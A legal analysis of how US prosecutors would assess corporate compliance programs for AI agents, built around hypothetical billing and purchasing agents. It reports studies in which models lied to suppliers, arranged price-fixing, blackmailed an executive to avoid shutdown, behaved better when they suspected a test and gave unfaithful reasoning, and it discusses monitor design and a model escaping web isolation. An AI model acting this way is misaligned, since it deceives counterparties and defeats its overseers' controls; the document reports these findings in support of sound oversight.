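Section 9-28.800 of the Justice Manual warns prosecutors about the "paper program", which has policies but too little staff, money or influence to apply them. Under the ECCP, prosecutors can look for one by asking whether management has refused the compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. A. Tysen Duva, who heads the Criminal Division, told a conference in October that it is critically important for boards and senior executives to approve ample resources for compliance (reported in Appel 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*).

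Prosecutors also compare the technology a company uses to make money with the technology it uses to detect risks. Many companies that adopted AI quickly could do badly in this comparison. If the hospital spends $3 million on billing software and gives one compliance officer a spreadsheet, the software will produce bills far faster than anyone can check them. The officer also needs access to the data. Even a senior officer can do little if only the vendor and the billing department can see what the software recommends.

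Some companies will use AI to monitor their other AI systems, and prosecutors may then ask how they measure the monitor's accuracy, precision and recall. For a monitor that looks for false bills, precision is the share of flagged bills that really are false, and recall is the share of false bills that it flags. A monitor that flags three bills a year, all of them false, has perfect precision but may miss thousands of other false bills. A company that reports only precision to its board has therefore not shown that the monitor works.

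Prosecutors also consider pay, because a billing manager whose bonus depends on revenue has a reason to ignore software that overcharges. They look at whether employees could meet their commercial targets while obeying the law, and whether the company has withheld or recovered pay after misconduct, which is stronger evidence than a policy that permits it.

Prosecutors pay particular attention to senior leaders. Smalley reports that when they decide whether to bring charges, they will consider how well a company's leaders appear to understand the risks of AI and address them with appropriate controls. Smalley does not say which of the memo's six principles this falls under. The ECCP already covers the board's compliance expertise and the information directors examined, and the memo seems to extend this to leaders' understanding of AI itself. Companies should also be able to explain how management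 stays aware of incidents and responds to them.

The hospital's directors should probably be able to say where the hospital uses AI in its billing, how that use could break the law, and who would tell them if it did. Directors presumably do not need to know how a neural network works.

Knowing more can increase a company's legal risk, but so can willful blindness, which may also lose the company credit when a court calculates its fine. It is safer for the company to find out and act on what it learns.

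### Whether it works in practice

Under the second principle, misconduct does not by itself show that a program was ineffective. This guards against hindsight bias, since prosecutors nearly always evaluate a program after something has gone wrong. They may credit a risk-based program that gave AI appropriate attention and resources even though it failed to prevent the crime.

The ECCP already contains almost the same sentence about programs that focus on "high-risk transactions", and the federal Sentencing Guidelines make the same point about failures to prevent or detect an offense. This approach makes practical sense because no program stops every crime. If each crime counted as proof of failure, companies would have much less reason to pay for a program.

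The word "may" gives prosecutors a lot of discretion, however, and they need a way to tell a decent program that was unlucky from a poor one. How the company found the problem is often the best evidence. Suppose two hospitals each use the same software to code 500 bills a day, and after an update 5% of the bills are false. One hospital compares a random sample with patients' records every week, notices the change after three weeks and suspends the software. The other relies on an annual audit and finds out after 300 days. Neither prevented the problem, but the first sent about 525 false bills and the second sent about 7,500.

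This is partly why early detection matters so much. In the passage Smalley quotes from the memo, detection that allows for prompt repair and self-reporting "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively". The ECCP is slightly firmer, since under it prosecutors *should* treat such detection as a strong indicator. The difference may not change any decisions, but defense lawyers will probably prefer to cite the older ECCP.

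Detection is also harder to fake than a policy, because a company can write an AI policy after the investigation starts but cannot go back and discover the false bills in March. The government has its own reason to reward companies that come forward. It often cannot see fraud inside a company, and a company that reports can provide the documents and witnesses needed to prosecute the people responsible.

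After misconduct is detected, prosecutors examine how the company fixed the problem. They expect an honest root-cause analysis that includes any earlier warnings the company missed. When AI is involved, blaming a model malfunction is not enough. The hospital could replace the vendor and still have a billing manager who ignored an analyst's warning, and an analyst who had nobody else to tell. Under the ECCP, prosecutors ask which controls failed, whether the people in charge of them faced consequences, and whether employees can report concerns confidentially without retaliation.

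The department's current standards for repair are similar. They include a root-cause analysis, an effective risk-based program, discipline for employees and retention of business records, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The hospital should also test its repairs, because prosecutors considering whether to impose an outside monitor look for evidence that the improved controls would prevent or detect similar misconduct.

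### Charges, settlements and monitors

Much of what a company gains from its compliance program depends on the single corporate enforcement policy that the department released on 10 March 2026. The policy covers every division's criminal cases except those under the Antitrust Division's leniency program (Mayer Brown, 2026). To qualify for a declination, the best outcome under the policy, a company must report the misconduct promptly, before the department learns of it from any other source. It must then cooperate, repair the harm, and pay forfeiture, disgorgement and restitution, according to JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Disgorgement means giving up the profits of the misconduct, so even a hospital that avoids charges would not keep those profits.

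A company that reports in good faith but falls short of those conditions can still get terms that include a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the Sentencing Guidelines range, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Solidifies Its Universal Policy for Corporate Cooperation Credits*. Companies that do not report themselves could face any outcome, up to a guilty plea.

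The compliance program therefore affects the outcome partly through timing. A hospital with weekly checks may learn of the false bills before the government does, in which case it could still receive a declination. If it first learns of them from a subpoena, it no longer has that chance, however well it cooperates afterwards.

Under an exception in the policy, a company remains eligible for a declination even if an employee has already alerted the government, as long as the company reports within 120 days of receiving the employee's internal whistleblower complaint, according to The Washington Times (2026). The hospital analyst's email to the billing manager might start the 120-day period. If the manager suppresses the email, the period could end before any executive hears of the problem. It is uncertain whether an email pointing out odd numbers counts as a complaint, so a careful company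 would make sure such messages reach someone independent of the department they concern.

Prosecutors have become less likely to impose monitors, which can be expensive and intrusive and which the company normally pays for. The department will not require one for a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). In *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, Galeotti (2025) had already narrowed their use by telling Criminal Division prosecutors to impose one only if the company could not otherwise be expected to build an effective program or prevent a repeat. In the same memo, Galeotti limited settlement terms to three years except in "exceedingly rare cases" and told prosecutors to consider ending agreements early.

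Under that test, the state of the program when the case settles can matter more than its state at the time of the crime. A hospital that has replaced its billing manager, introduced weekly checks and shown that they work has a strong argument against a monitor. An AI developer whose models escape again after each round of repairs would have a weaker one.

Blanche, as Deputy Attorney General, said the policy would let "well-intentioned businesses" know they would be rewarded for reporting, cooperating and fixing problems, as quoted in AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The department may find it difficult to keep that promise consistently, because more officials can now approve a settlement. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, only the head of that division could approve one. According to Paul, Weiss, the 2026 policy gives that power to the head of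 the relevant division, the local US attorney or both, in coordination with the Deputy Attorney General's office.

### What the Fraud Division adds

Prosecutors in the new Fraud Division should follow the department's wider policies on corporate enforcement, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. The division did not introduce a separate system of credit. The main changes are in which cases its prosecutors take most seriously and how they hear about them.

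In corporate fraud cases, prosecutors "must place great weight" on a new list of factors when they consider charges. These include whether the matter involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. False Medicare bills clearly involve a government program, so a hospital that submitted them would need its compliance program to offset a factor that presumably favors charges. A retailer whose AI misleads other private businesses would not have that factor to offset.

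The division is also creating a whistleblower program to encourage substantial tips about business fraud, and the department's Corporate Enforcement Section will check whether companies keep the promises in their criminal settlements (Appel, 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*). More tips make it riskier for a company to wait after finding a problem, because employees like the analyst who got no answer from the billing manager will be able to take their concerns to the division.

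A company may also have to persuade more than one office. Day and colleagues warn that overlapping mandates could lead to parallel investigations in which prosecutors reach different views. Two teams might disagree, for example, about whether the hospital's weekly checks are a serious effort or far too few for software that handles every bill.

### How a program changes the fine

A judge sentencing a convicted company consults the US Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. Prosecutors also use them as the starting point for fines in negotiated settlements. The long-standing formula for organizations, in Chapter 8, multiplies a base fine by numbers that depend on how blameworthy the company was.

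The base fine is normally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The exclusion of other losses could matter in AI cases. If the software overcharged for a month before anyone had reason to suspect it, the hospital can argue that losses from that month should not count, though its gains from that month still might.

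The formula then gives the company a culpability score, which starts at 5. The score rises for factors such as senior managers' involvement, earlier offenses and obstruction of justice. It falls by 3 if the company had an effective compliance program at the time of the offense. It falls by another 5 if the company promptly reported the crime, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, or by another 2 if it only cooperated and accepted responsibility.

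With a base fine of $10 million and no points added, the results are as follows.

| What earns the hospital credit | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6–12 million |
| An effective program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| An effective program, cooperation and acceptance | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
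| Self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
| An effective program, self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance | −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

The multipliers stop falling at a score of 0, so a hospital that starts at 5 and earns full credit for reporting itself gains nothing more, in this calculation, from having had an effective program. The program credit matters more if the hospital did not report first or started with a higher score. A similar conviction in the previous five years, for example, would raise its starting score to 7. Self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance would then reduce its fine range to $4–8 million, and an effective program would reduce it again to $0.5–2 million.

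The 3-point credit is also easy to lose. A company loses it if it unreasonably delayed telling the government after learning of the offense. It generally loses it if top executives, the senior managers of a unit with at least 200 employees, or the people responsible for compliance took part in the crime, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it. If the guilty person was less senior but had substantial authority, the Guidelines presume that the program was ineffective unless the company proves otherwise. The hospital's billing manager may well fall into this group.

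There is an exception to the rules about guilty managers, but it has four conditions:

- The people who run the compliance program report directly to the board or a similar body.
- The program detected the offense before outsiders did, or were reasonably likely to.
- The company promptly reported the offense to the government.
- Nobody with operational responsibility for compliance took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

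To earn the 5-point credit, the company must report within a reasonably prompt time after learning of the offense and before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation. A hospital that reports only after a journalist calls may get 2 points instead of 5.

The department's enforcement policy can reduce the fine further. Suppose the hospital reported in good faith but too late for the 5 points, so its fine range is $6–12 million. If prosecutors take 50% to 75% off the bottom of the range, the hospital would pay between $1.5 million and $3 million. It would still owe restitution, and the government could also pursue it under the False Claims Act.

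### How often companies receive credit for an existing program

Courts have almost never given the 3-point credit. *Thirty Years of Innovation and Influence* (2022), the US Sentencing Commission's review of the organizational guidelines, found that 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 (about 0.2%) received it. About nine in ten of the organizations sentenced had no compliance program.

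These figures probably understate the value of a good program. Most of the organizations in the data had fewer than 50 employees, and the data exclude companies that prosecutors declined to charge because of their programs. Still, 11 cases in three decades is very few, and a company would be unwise to build a program mainly to get this discount.

Prosecutors have occasionally given companies public credit for an existing program, and the best-known case is Morgan Stanley in 2012. Garth Peterson, a managing director in the bank's Chinese real estate business, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade its internal controls in a scheme that enriched Peterson and a Chinese official. The department declined to act against the bank, noting that it had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law seven times and sent at least 35 reminders to comply. The bank had also reported the matter and cooperated,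 so it is hard to know how much the program alone affected the decision.

The case is hard to apply to AI. The training and reminders helped show that Peterson was a rogue employee who knew the rules and chose to break them. Reminding an AI agent 35 times to obey the law would not show anything similar, and a prosecutor would want to know what the company did to check whether the reminders worked.

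Several other cases that lawyers cite show credit for what companies did after the crime, but don't show that their earlier compliance programs were good. The software company SAP received a 40% fine reduction in a foreign bribery case. It had withheld pay from culpable employees and defended that decision in court, according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. The commodities trader Trafigura received only 10%, which Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, linked to late production of evidence, its stance in negotiations and mixed efforts to fix its problems. Argentieri also said that timely disclosure and full cooperation were central to the department's decision in a case involving the consulting firm BCG, Corporate Compliance Insights reports.

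Some critics doubt that prosecutors can recognize a good program. Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and that they may largely serve to make a company look respectable and lower its liability. If the law rewards easily visible features, such as a code of conduct or a training course, companies will adopt them whether or not they work.

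Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes were more hopeful in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018). They agreed that many programs accomplish little, but blamed poor measurement. A company may report that 98% of its employees completed a course without checking whether it changed their behavior. On this view, companies can improve their programs by measuring results, and prosecutors can ask to see the measurements.

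The criticism is more pressing now that AI can write a plausible forty-page policy in a few minutes, which makes the documents in a compliance file weaker evidence of effort than they were in 2003. Prosecutors would learn more from the weekly comparisons of bills with patients' records, especially from any week when the results were bad enough for the hospital to turn the software off.

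## Authority, monitoring and testing when work is handed to AI agents

Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight. For instance, a furniture company's agent could email its supplier, a timber mill, at 2 a.m. and claim that a rival has offered the same oak for 9% less, when no such offer exists. The mill matches the price, and the agent orders $180,000 of oak.

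A human buyer who knowingly told that lie might be guilty of wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property through important false statements sent electronically. Courts allow some bluffing. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction based on deception about the terms the parties to a deal would accept. But an invented offer is harder to excuse because it is a false statement of fact. A criminal case would depend on what people at the company knew, for example whether the purchasing manager had seen earlier invented offers and let the agent carry on.

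Under the memo's fourth principle, prosecutors would also consider what the company permitted, who oversaw it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the task's risks. An agent that reorders printer paper needs much less supervision than one that negotiates six-figure contracts.

When several groups set up an agent, they can easily leave no one responsible for it. At the furniture maker, purchasing set a savings target, IT connected the agent to the email system, and a vendor supplied the model. Each may assume that one of the others is monitoring the agent. The company needs a named person who sees what the agent does, can switch it off and has time to do the job.

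### Why telling an agent to follow the law is not enough

According to the memo, as quoted by Smalley, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do "not by themselves establish effectiveness". Both are useful, but each has a fairly obvious weakness.

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but usually not whether those actions are honest. The furniture maker has to let its agent email suppliers, and that permission lets the agent send false emails as well as true ones. Permissions can also fail technically. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

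A company can easily instruct an AI agent to follow the law, but that instruction competes with the other goals the company has given the agent. Several recent experiments have tested what agents do when a business target conflicts with a rule.

Li, Fung, Weiss and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace scenarios in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Each scenario tied the agent's performance to a numerical target and came in two versions, one with instructions that pushed the agent directly toward a violation and one with only pressure to meet the target. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of the 12 between 30% and 50%. Some models later classified their own actions as unethical when the researchers asked them to evaluate those actions separately. Reminding such a model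 of the rule may not help much, because it can already identify the violation.

For a company choosing a vendor, picking a model near the bottom of the range might prevent more misconduct than any instructions the company could write.

*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, describes an experiment closer to the timber case. The company, which tests AI agents on business tasks, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated vending machine business to run for one year, with $500 to start. The model had to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. It finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for the previous best model. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and promised a customer a refund that it then chose not to pay. In a version with competing vending machines, it emailed its competitors and arranged for them to charge the same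 prices.

Humans who made that last arrangement would be committing a felony under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and there were signs that the model had detected that the business was a simulation. Still, a purchasing department under pressure to cut costs could easily write similar instructions.

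*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, tested how much an explicit prohibition helps, which neither earlier experiment shows. The researchers placed 16 models in a fictional company with an ordinary business goal and access to its email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the AI system down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. When the researchers added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, the rate fell to 37%.

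That is a large improvement, and a good reason to give agents specific instructions. But this prohibition was far more precise than "follow the law", and the model still violated it in more than a third of runs. The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figures don't estimate how often an office agent will commit blackmail. The models were also old by December 2026. Newer ones may do much better, but a company would need to test its own agent to find out.

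### Pricing agents that arrive at high prices by themselves

An agent can also cause harm without clearly violating an instruction to follow the law. The best-studied example is pricing software, which is already common. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research that found it widespread on Amazon Marketplace, where many sellers' programs in effect compete with other programs.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used simple learning programs to set prices repeatedly. They measured the sellers' profits on a scale from 0% (normal competition) to 100% (acting as a single monopoly). The programs typically reached 70% to 90%, although they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

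Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found something similar with large language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first released in 2024). Two agents running on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round they saw past prices and their own results, and could leave notes for later rounds. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The agents' notes suggested that they were partly trying to avoid price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this kind of result autonomous because no human has to design the agents to collude.

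The wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. One set included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product, and it led to lower prices than the other set. An employee could add or delete a sentence like that without thinking of it as a legal decision.

These results may not carry over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when the agents differ, for instance in how much weight they give to future profit. Suppose two sellers each earn $15 a week while both keep prices high, and $10 a week under normal competition. A seller that undercuts the other earns $22 in the first week, but the high prices then collapse, so it gains $7 once and loses $5 in every later week. An agent that gives weight to profit over the next two months will keep its price high, but one that considers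 only this week's profit will cut it, and one such agent is enough to restore competition. The paper also notes that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for researchers to observe the effects at scale.

Price-fixing under the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so two agents that each react to the other's prices may keep them high without breaking that law. An agent told to obey the law could therefore do so and still overcharge customers. The legal position changes if the agents email each other about prices, as they did in the vending machine experiment, or if managers at competing companies deliberately choose the same software to keep prices high. Companies have some reason to be careful even in unclear cases. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ Antitrust Division’s reported AI use raises the eDiscovery bar* repeats a May 2026 report that a department official listed algorithmic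 pricing among the conduct under investigation.

### Limiting the agent's authority

A company that wants to satisfy the fourth principle can sensibly start with the three practices Weiss named when the Department of Justice announced the memo: limited authority, real-time monitoring and independent testing.

Limiting authority means deciding which systems the agent can reach, whom it can contact, how much it can spend and which steps need a person's approval. The furniture maker could let its agent negotiate with approved suppliers at night but hold any order above $10,000 until a buyer approves it in the morning. Such limits matter partly because a bad order can be hard to undo. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. If the agent orders twice as much oak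 as the company needs, the company may have to buy all of it.

Spending limits work well against large and obvious mistakes. They also reduce the damage if an outsider manipulates the agent, for example by hiding text in an email that the agent treats as an instruction from its owner.

An agent could get around a $50,000 cap on each order by buying the same $180,000 of oak in four orders of $45,000, so the company should also limit the daily total for each supplier. The company should also keep the agent out of the system that records approvals. Bloomberg Law quotes Argentieri giving "false approvals and documentation generated by AI" as an example of what prosecutors would consider under the 2024 ECCP. Argentieri was discussing criminal schemes that use new technology, but an agent that can write its own approvals creates much the same problem.

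No spending limit would have stopped the false email to the mill, because the email costs nothing to send and the discount lowers the price of the order.

Requiring approval for everything is not a good solution either. If the agent sends 1,000 emails a month and a buyer needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 50 hours a month. The buyer will probably start approving emails without reading them, leaving the company with a record of human oversight that mostly didn't happen. It would be better to require approval only for the few steps that are expensive, hard to reverse or legally sensitive.

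### Monitoring its effects in real time

Monitoring should cover what the agent does to other people and to the company's accounts. This usually means software that compares each action with a rule or a normal pattern, and alerts someone or blocks the action if it looks wrong. For the furniture maker, an inexpensive and effective rule would be to hold any email that mentions a rival offer unless the company's records contain a matching quote.

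An alert sent at 2 a.m. is of little use if nobody opens the inbox until 9, after the mill has cut its price and loaded the truck. A company that lets an agent act at night needs either a person on call or software that can stop the agent automatically.

A more general monitor might be a second AI model that reads every outgoing email and looks for deception. Suppose 10 of the agent's 1,000 monthly emails contain a false claim. If the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest emails, it will produce about 29 alerts a month, of which nine are real. One person could easily read them. At a company whose agents send a million emails a month, the same monitor would produce almost 29,000 alerts, and the company would need either many people to review them or a better monitor.

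Some problems are hard to see in any single action. An agent might reveal one supplier's confidential price to another over several emails that each look harmless. High prices like those in the pricing experiments are also hard to spot, because each price may look like a normal response to the market. To notice them, a company would need to look at its margins over months and ask why competitors have stopped undercutting it.

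A company could instead read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which may reveal a plan to invent a rival offer. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested such reasoning in nine language models that set prices in markets with two or three sellers. It measured separately whether a model reported its intentions accurately and whether its reasoning was structurally faithful, meaning roughly that the factors it cited were the ones that drove its prices. The most collusive model accurately reported that it aimed to cooperate, but its account of how it set prices was unfaithful. The most structurally faithful model still kept prices above the competitive level in both two-seller and three-seller markets.

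A company could therefore read an accurate account of an agent's reasoning, find nothing alarming, and miss the high prices that resulted. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, since it would have exposed the first model's intentions, but the company also has to check the prices.

### Independent testing

Testing can find problems that monitoring would catch only once they were affecting real suppliers. The furniture maker could connect its agent to a copy of its purchasing system, with invented suppliers, and give it a savings target that it can reach only by lying. A good agent would miss the target and report the failure. The testers should also vary the wording of the instructions, given how much one sentence affected prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

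The people who test an agent should have no stake in its success. That rules out the vendor, which wants to sell the product, and the purchasing department, which has already promised the savings to management. A company could hire an outside firm, or a smaller company could use its own finance or legal staff, provided they can report bad results to someone senior and delay the launch.

Tests are better at finding common failures than at ruling out rare ones. An agent that lies in 1% of its emails has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without lying, and a 5% chance of getting through 300. If it then sent 1,000 emails a month, about ten of them would be false. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need around 30,000 clean tests. This may be affordable if software runs and grades the tests, but somebody would then have to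 check the grading.

Agents may also behave better when they recognize a test. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote down whether it believed the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, since something else about those runs might explain both the belief and the behavior. But it suggests that a clean result is more convincing if the invented suppliers write like real ones.

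Test results also go out of date, because a new model or rewritten instructions can change the agent's behavior. If a company tests an agent carefully in January and accepts four updates by June, the January results may no longer hold.

Testing can cause harm if the test environment is not secure, as OpenAI and Anthropic found. If a furniture maker tests a purchasing agent, the agent could easily email a real timber mill by mistake, though it is unlikely to break into another company's network.

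### Weak and reasonable controls for the overnight order

The practices cover one another's gaps to some extent. The table shows how they might fit together for the furniture maker.

| | Weak controls | Reasonable controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The agent can email anyone and place orders of any size | It negotiates with approved suppliers and places small orders, while larger ones wait for a buyer |
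| **Responsibility** | Purchasing and IT each assume the other is in charge | A named purchasing manager and a deputy can both switch the agent off |
| **Instructions** | Get the best price and follow the law | Mention a rival offer only if the quote is on file, and report a missed target honestly |
| **Monitoring** | A weekly summary of savings | Software holds emails with unsupported claims and alerts the person on call |
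| **Testing** | The vendor's demonstration | Finance staff test the agent with invented suppliers before launch and after each update |
| **If something goes wrong** | Restart the agent | Stop the agent, correct the false statement and search earlier emails for others |

Under the weak controls, the company would probably see the overnight deal as a success. The weekly summary would show a 9% saving, and nobody would have a reason to open the email. Under the reasonable controls, the software holds the email because it mentions an offer with no quote on file. In the morning the purchasing manager finds the message blocked and no order placed. The company has lost a few hours and perhaps a discount it should not have had.

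The agent might still mislead the mill in a way the rule doesn't cover, such as by hinting that the company is about to close its account. If that happened, the furniture maker could at least explain why it chose these controls and what it learned from testing them.

A workshop with ten employees would not need most of this. It could let the agent draft emails and have the owner send them. This limits the agent's authority more strictly than the larger company does, and adds almost no work at five emails a day.

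### The Accord as a yardstick

The memo calls the White House Accord informative, which presumably means that a prosecutor can use it for ideas about what good controls look like. Following the Accord does not guarantee lenient treatment.

The Accord describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

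- Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

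Much of the first layer, such as preventing an AI from helping someone build a chemical weapon, is irrelevant to a furniture maker's purchasing agent. The way the layers are organized is much more familiar. Banks and large public companies already separate the people who run a control from those who check it, and listed companies must have outside auditors and a board audit committee of independent directors. Such a company could add its AI agents to the existing system without inventing a new one.

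The full structure would be far too expensive for smaller businesses. A family company may not have any independent directors to form a committee. But it can still apply the underlying principle that someone other than the agent's operator should check the agent and be able to report problems to the owner. Prosecutors should accept this simpler arrangement, since they are supposed to adapt their questions to a company's size and risks.

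The Accord is voluntary, but it is harder to ignore now that the Attorney General has cited it to every federal prosecutor. A cautious lawyer may advise clients to copy all four layers in case someone asks, which would be a poor use of money for most companies. According to Mascellino, President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. This suggests that the White House had the signatories in mind, not their customers.

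The Accord is also an untested standard. Deutscher reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, and some of those companies still had serious incidents. A prosecutor should therefore be no more impressed by a company for having all four layers on paper than for telling its agent to follow the law.

Ordinary businesses may get more practical help from standards written for them. The startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives, according to Deutscher. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if companies adopt its standard, but an insurer also has reason to care whether the controls prevent losses. The participants came from very large companies, and a small manufacturer would still have to simplify the framework.

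### Developers, deployers and users

Neither Robinson nor Smalley describes different standards for companies depending on whether they develop, deploy or use AI, and Weiss addressed the three practices to the whole industry. But expectations still differ between companies in practice, because the fourth principle depends on what each company permitted and what risks it could reasonably control.

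In the timber case, the developer, which trained the model, is best placed to test whether the model tends to lie under pressure and to warn customers when an update changes its behavior. The deployer, the vendor that turned the model into a purchasing agent, decides whether the product has spending limits, whether they are on by default, and whether customers can see what the agent sends. The user, the furniture maker, knows its suppliers, sets the savings target and chooses how much to let the agent do alone.

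A company can have more than one of these roles. If the furniture maker's own programmers built the agent on a rented model, they also made the decisions a vendor would otherwise make, so the company could not blame a vendor for leaving the spending limits off.

Even with three companies involved, each can wrongly rely on the others. The laboratory may have tested the model only in general conversation, the vendor may have assumed that the laboratory had dealt with dishonesty, and the furniture maker may have taken the vendor's word for it. The contract between the vendor and the furniture maker should therefore state who tests for what, who receives the results, and how much notice the vendor must give before it changes the model. If the vendor refuses to give notice, the furniture maker can still run its own tests every month and keep the overnight spending limit low.

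## Whether records can show what people and AI systems did

Suppose federal prosecutors ask the furniture maker about the invented offer two years after its agent sent it. The purchasing manager has left, the vendor has changed the model twice, and nobody remembers the order, so the company has little evidence except its records.

The reliable account that prosecutors look for under the memo's fifth principle includes people's instructions, decisions and warnings as well as the AI system's actions. Robinson reports several more specific questions:

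- Can independent personnel rebuild an agent's actions across different systems and third parties?
- Can the company preserve evidence once an investigation begins?
- If the company chose "zero data retention", under which its AI provider does not store prompts and outputs, was that reasonable given the risks?
- Did the company keep other evidence?

"Independent" presumably means people who did not build or run the agent. If only the purchasing manager can interpret the logs, the company depends on someone who may be a suspect.

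Records of human conduct will usually matter more for guilt than records of what the AI system did. A log of the false email shows what the agent did, but a message in which the manager tells a colleague to leave the agent alone because its bluffs are working would show that the manager knew about the deception and let it continue. Good records can help convict people as well as clear them. Without records, prosecutors still have to prove their case, but the company will struggle to show that its controls were effective.

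### What a useful record contains

For the overnight order, the evidence would probably be in at least four places.

| Item | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and prompts | What people told the agent to do, and what information it had | The company or the agent's vendor, and sometimes the AI provider |
| Outputs | What the model wrote | The same |
| Tool calls (the model's requests for other software to act) | Which emails the agent tried to send and which orders it tried to place | The software running the agent |
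| Results of those calls | What the agent actually sent and bought | The email and purchasing systems, and the timber mill |
| Permissions | What the agent could do that night | The company's IT department or the vendor |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted | The vendor and the AI provider |
| Approvals and alerts | Who knew, and how they responded | The purchasing system and employees' inboxes |

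Each record is weak evidence on its own. An output may contain a draft that the agent never sent. An IT system may show the agent's current permissions but not those it had two years ago. Timestamps can also mislead, since one system might record an order at 2:10 a.m. New York time and another might record the same order at 7:10 a.m. universal time. A shared reference number for every step of a task makes it much easier to connect the records.

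The company also needs a contractual right to the vendor's logs, and the agent should not be able to edit any of them. Anthropic similarly keeps a log of each time its own reviewers see retained customer data, and the reviewers cannot change that log.

A company can easily test its records by asking someone in finance, every few months, to reconstruct what people and AI systems did on an old order. If that takes three weeks and the vendor's help, the test has revealed a problem with the records before a prosecutor finds it.

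### Why running the model again may not reproduce the act

A company with incomplete logs may not be able to find out what an AI agent did by giving the same model the same task again. The provider may have retired the model. The agent's inbox, the price of oak and the web pages it read will have changed. Models also usually generate each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an honest email on one run and a false one on the next.

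Turning off that deliberate randomness does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The main cause was that the server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. The researchers got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting the relevant software, but a customer renting a model usually can't do that.

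A small difference can matter for an agent because each step affects the next. If one word changes the mill's reply, the rest of the negotiation may go differently.

Reruns can help estimate how often the model invents an offer, but they cannot establish what the agent wrote to the mill that night. If the model invents one in 40 of 100 reconstructions, the company probably should have caught the problem in testing.

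### What a model's own explanation is worth

An investigator could also ask the agent why it sent the email. It would probably give a fluent answer, but the answer would be weak evidence.

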